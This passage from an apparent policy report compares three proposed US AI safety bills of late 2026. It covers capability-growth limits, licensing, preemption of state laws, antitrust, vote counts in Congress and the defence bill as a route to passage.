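Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE draft as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI that improves itself. The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without human supervision.

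A limit on capability growth needs a unit of measurement. One candidate is the length of software task that a model can complete on its own, which the evaluator METR has found to double about every four months. If a company's best model can handle an eight-hour task today, the company would reach 64-hour tasks after a year on the existing trend. If CAISI allowed the length to double only once every six months, the company would reach 32 hours after a year and 64 hours after 18 months.

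Such a limit would be difficult to enforce. A developer cannot always predict what a training run will produce, so it could exceed the limit by accident. It could also train a model that scored modestly on the chosen test but did much better at other things. Inputs are easier to check because an inspector can count chips or the AI agents working on research. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit on inputs would restrain capabilities less each year. CAISI would probably have to use both kinds of limit and revise them often.

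The draft allows these limits but doesn't require them. CAISI is part of a department run by a member of Trump's cabinet, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so CAISI might never impose any limits while he is in office. The 18-month delay makes that even more likely. If the bill became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, a few weeks before Trump's term ends, so in practice the next president would decide whether to use the power.

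### The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a larger AI safety package, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. In September he had asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could impose them on every company.

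The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues suggest that this would in effect put the Trump administration's informal control over releases into law, which could help developers if the statute included deadlines and a right of appeal.

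Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would prescribe the least. It also relies on independent verification organisations but contains no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would have to argue that the model itself was dangerous, rather than that it had failed a federal standard.

The difference between licensing and a power to block matters most when officials are slow or unsure. Suppose a developer wants to sell a model with strong hacking abilities, but the regulator cannot decide whether it is safe. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer cannot sell the model until the regulator approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can start selling unless the regulator blocks it. The SAFE draft falls between them, because the model must meet federal standards but the developer does not need a licence.

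The table compares the three texts. "Unknown" means that no public account of the bill describes a provision on the subject.

| Subject | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) |
| Coverage | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | Advanced AI models | Frontier models; the July version covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
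| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block a model | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary | Yes | Yes |
| Licence needed for release | No, but models must meet federal standards | Yes | No |
| Liability | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Unknown | Unknown |
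| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start date | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | Unknown | Unknown; the July version gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks |

### Whether the new bills change antitrust law

None of the three bills is known to change antitrust law. Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision, and the SAFE sponsors did not mention one when they announced their outline, but both summaries are short and could have left out a minor clause. It is also unclear whether the rest of Schiff's package repeats the antitrust exemption he introduced in July.

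The SAFE draft contains no antitrust exemption, but it could reduce the need for one because developers could obey limits that CAISI ordered without it. Some antitrust risk would remain because the draft would let CAISI make a company specify its own bounds. If two rivals privately agreed on a figure before submitting it, a customer could argue that they had agreed to restrict output.

Federal limits also would not give companies new protection for exchanging warnings, so Schiff has reason to keep pursuing the July bill even if Congress passes one of the new ones.

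### Why stronger state laws would survive

In June, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year bar on some state laws, and in July they proposed a narrower one. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden a stronger state law, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The June draft would preempt state AI laws because Obernolte wanted it to. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support such a bill, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

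Several AI safety groups supported the July bill because of its narrower clause, but unions and consumer groups did not. That split had closed by 16 September, when a broad coalition sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". After that, a sponsor who proposed preempting state laws could expect opposition from groups that had been willing to compromise in July.

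The letter also asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave state laws in place, but it lacks the binding standards.

The election then changed the Democrats' bargaining position. In July they were the minority in both chambers, and a bill without Republican partners had no chance of a vote. From January they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. But the letter came seven weeks before the election, so the result cannot explain the whole change.

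Some Republicans also prefer a federal minimum. Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which seems to be part of its appeal for Maloy. Republican governors helped defeat the 2025 attempts to override state AI laws.

A federal minimum standard can still override a few state rules. If a state ordered a developer to publish test results that a federal regulator had ordered it to keep secret, the developer could not obey both orders, and a court would normally apply the federal one.

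Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, most likely because it now keeps stronger state laws. In July his office promoted the bill as giving developers "a single, clear national standard", which the revised version cannot offer. The power to block models is a less likely obstacle, because he had already sponsored emergency orders in July. He may also be waiting to see what the new majority will offer. Democrats will not need him in the House, but without him the bill will have more difficulty winning support from Republican senators and the White House.

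### Amodei's second essay and the replies

In September Amodei asked for government support for coordinated pacing without specifying what the law should do. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

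The wait would interrupt the process that worried him in September, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on its successor. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and relies on the latest one for all its research. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months, so in three years the company would build four models instead of six. The real delay would probably be shorter, since the company's staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

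A wait is simpler to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because an evaluator inside the company can see when a new model starts doing research. Defining "much stronger" is the hard part. A company could release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had gone through a wait. If the SAFE draft became law, CAISI could arguably impose a wait under its power to limit the inputs to AI development.

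If the wait became law, companies would need an antitrust exemption only to agree on a longer one or to begin before Congress acted.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would end up with rules that served them. This is a fair concern about embedded evaluators and repeated audits, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is less convincing about the wait, which would most burden whichever company had just built the strongest model. But that company would also benefit if the rule held back a rival about to overtake it.

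Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September essay, but none is known to have accepted a waiting period set by law. In early December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The SAFE draft's rules on human oversight have a similar aim, but a company can share it and still oppose the bill.

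The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long favoured lighter rules. Its scholars argue that laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover many of the harms AI could cause, and that Congress should fill specific gaps without requiring approval for new technology. They also worry that heavy rules would protect large companies from new competitors. Their argument works better for a biased hiring tool than for an AI agent that hacks a hospital, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent, as Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing. Someone who accepted Cato's approach could still support a narrow law to close that gap, and would have more reason to object to the MONITOR Act's licences.

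Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants much more than Amodei does. He has proposed legislation to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI" and to ban systems that humanity cannot fully control. He wants this to apply worldwide, which Congress could not achieve without agreements with other governments. As of mid-September, no vote had been scheduled on his proposal, John Kennedy's kill-switch bill or Hawley's testing bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

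Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also wants a pause, but a pause has much less visible support in Congress than testing does. In 2027, the idea may mainly help the sponsors of the SAFE draft present their bill as the moderate option.

### The calendar and the committees

Sponsors whose bills lapse on 3 January can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it will need a new number, new cosponsors and a new referral to committee, and any earlier progress in committee is lost. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any still waiting when they lapse will have to go back to committee.

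Trump could also pocket veto any bill that reaches him after 22 December. If Congress adjourns during the ten days a president has to consider a bill, he can kill it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress cannot override him.

The House sent the July version of the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which should help her get a hearing there. The SAFE draft may also have to go to a third committee, Judiciary, because of its liability rules. Each chair could ask for changes or delay the bill. Democrats will take over as chairs of all these committees in January, and the party's leaders can put more pressure on them than Trahan and her allies could put on Republican chairs in 2026.

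In the Senate, bills on developers' duties will probably go to the Commerce Committee, where a Democrat will replace Ted Cruz as chair. Cruz will no longer decide whether Hawley's testing bill receives a markup, but he can still use the Senate floor to slow bills he dislikes.

Besides Slotkin's idea of a joint committee on AI like the postwar one on nuclear technology, there is a proposal for a new Senate committee on AI. Unlike most joint committees, the nuclear committee could send bills to the floor, which made it unusually powerful. A new committee with that power could spare sponsors some disputes over jurisdiction. One that could only hold hearings would give AI more attention but leave other committees' control over bills unchanged.

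Committee chairs seldom welcome losing part of their jurisdiction, and creating a new committee could take months. A permanent Senate committee would require a change to the chamber's standing rules, and ending debate on a rule change takes two thirds of the senators voting, more than a bill needs. The Senate could instead set up a select committee by resolution, as it did for intelligence in 1976, which would normally need only 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Supporters of the three bills might therefore do better to start with existing committees.

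### How many Republicans each route would need

The table shows how many Republican votes are needed at each step, assuming every seat is filled, every member votes, and all Democrats and their independent allies vote in favour. The figures for the current Congress use the 2024 election results, which gave Democrats 215 House seats and a Senate caucus of 47. The figures for the next Congress use 260 House seats and a Senate caucus of 56.

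| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed until 3 January | Republicans needed from January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a bill in the House by the ordinary route | 218 | 3 | 0 |
| Pass a bill in the House under suspension of the rules | 290 | 75 | 30 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate after debate ends | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 75 | 30 |
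| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 20 | 11 |

Two House races were still undecided on 4 December. If Democrats won both, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 for a two-thirds vote.

On current figures, three Republicans would be enough to pass a bill in the House, but Republican leaders decide which bills reach the floor. A majority of members can force a vote with a discharge petition, though only after a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. The MONITOR Act is a Senate bill, and the SAFE sponsors have published only a draft, so a petition could not bring either measure to the House floor before January.

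In the new House, Democrats could lose the votes of 42 of their own members and still pass a bill, which is a comfortable margin even though the party is divided over AI. Members from districts with large technology employers could oppose the MONITOR Act's licences without defeating the bill. The House is therefore the easiest remaining step for any of the three bills.

Passing a bill will be much harder in the Senate. Supporters will need at least four Republican votes, plus one more for each Democrat who votes no. If six Democrats voted against the SAFE draft because of its liability rules, it would need ten Republican votes.

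Hawley is the most obvious Republican to support one of the bills, since he has sponsored compulsory testing and wants companies to be liable for reckless design. Kennedy wants a kill switch but would let the companies control it. Jim Banks of Indiana has sponsored the antitrust exemption, which is little indication of whether he would support new duties. Even if all three voted for the same bill, it would be one vote short. None of the three bills has a Republican sponsor in the Senate, and only the SAFE draft has one in the House.

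Reconciliation, the budget procedure that avoids a filibuster, would not work for most of what supporters want. A fee on developers might qualify, but a testing requirement or a power to block models would face the same objection as the 2025 moratorium on state laws.

Trump could veto any bill that passed. An override in the new Congress would need votes from at least 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is possible, but few Republicans would want to vote against their own president on an issue where most of them have not yet taken a position.

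The president's position is harder to predict than his public statements suggest. He and Sacks have both attacked strong regulation, but his administration has intervened in model releases and persuaded six companies to sign the voluntary White House Accord. A bill that put some of this into law might appeal to officials who want clearer authority, but it might also annoy them if it required them to explain their decisions to a judge.

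Preemption, which Trump has already asked Congress for, is the concession most likely to win over both him and more Republican senators. If Democrats offered it, they could lose the groups that signed the September letter, and perhaps Maloy. A compromise might override state laws only where a federal rule on the same subject was already in force. That would address the complaint that earlier texts removed state protections too soon, but it would still fall short of what the groups requested, because states could not set stricter rules than the federal one.

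### What the defence bill could carry

The National Defense Authorization Act remains the best way to pass a small AI measure. The leaders of the armed services committees usually negotiate the final text, and they can include measures that neither chamber has debated separately. They tend to accept provisions with a clear link to national security and few determined opponents.

Chip export controls fit that description, and Senate negotiators were considering three such measures in July. So does George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan's bill to have CAISI track how well AI can do its own research, because it would request information without limiting anyone's work. Negotiators might also accept protection for sharing information about foreign attacks on AI models.

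The three main bills would be hard to attach to the defence bill. Provisions on licences, liability or state laws would each draw opponents into a negotiation whose leaders mainly want to finish the bill. The chairs of the committees responsible for those subjects would also expect to be consulted, and any of them could object. Republicans ran into these problems in 2025, when they tried to add preemption of state AI laws to that year's defence bill and gave up within weeks.

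Supporters of measures left out of the 2027 defence bill can try again with the next one, which Democratic chairs will write. Its final text will probably not be ready until late 2027. It will still need the signature of President Trump, who vetoed a defence bill over technology policy in 2020.

### Where the antitrust exemption stands

S. 5105, the Senate version of the bill to let AI companies share risk information and agree on delays, went to the Judiciary Committee in July. It has had no known vote in committee or on the floor. Like the other bills, it and Bob Latta's House version will lapse on 3 January.

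Unlike the sponsors of the three main bills, the sponsors of S. 5105 have a Republican partner in each chamber. But counting votes by party is less useful for this bill, because it divides both parties in a different way. Hawley, the Republican most likely to vote for compulsory testing, has said there is "no world" in which he would support an exemption. Democrats who campaign against corporate concentration may agree with him. If ten of the 56 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the bill, Schiff and Banks would need 14 Republicans to end debate.

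Because Hawley opposes the bill, its supporters cannot rely on unanimous consent either. The Trump administration's "moat-digging" remark suggests that Trump might veto the bill if it passes.

The part of the bill on sharing information has better prospects than the part on delays. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, and in July the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation attacks. Most critics of an exemption have focused on agreements to slow down. If the sponsors separated the two parts, the part on sharing information could plausibly pass in a defence bill. The part on delays would then have to pass without the national security argument that attracted many of its supporters, and the companies that asked in September for help with a slowdown would still not have it.
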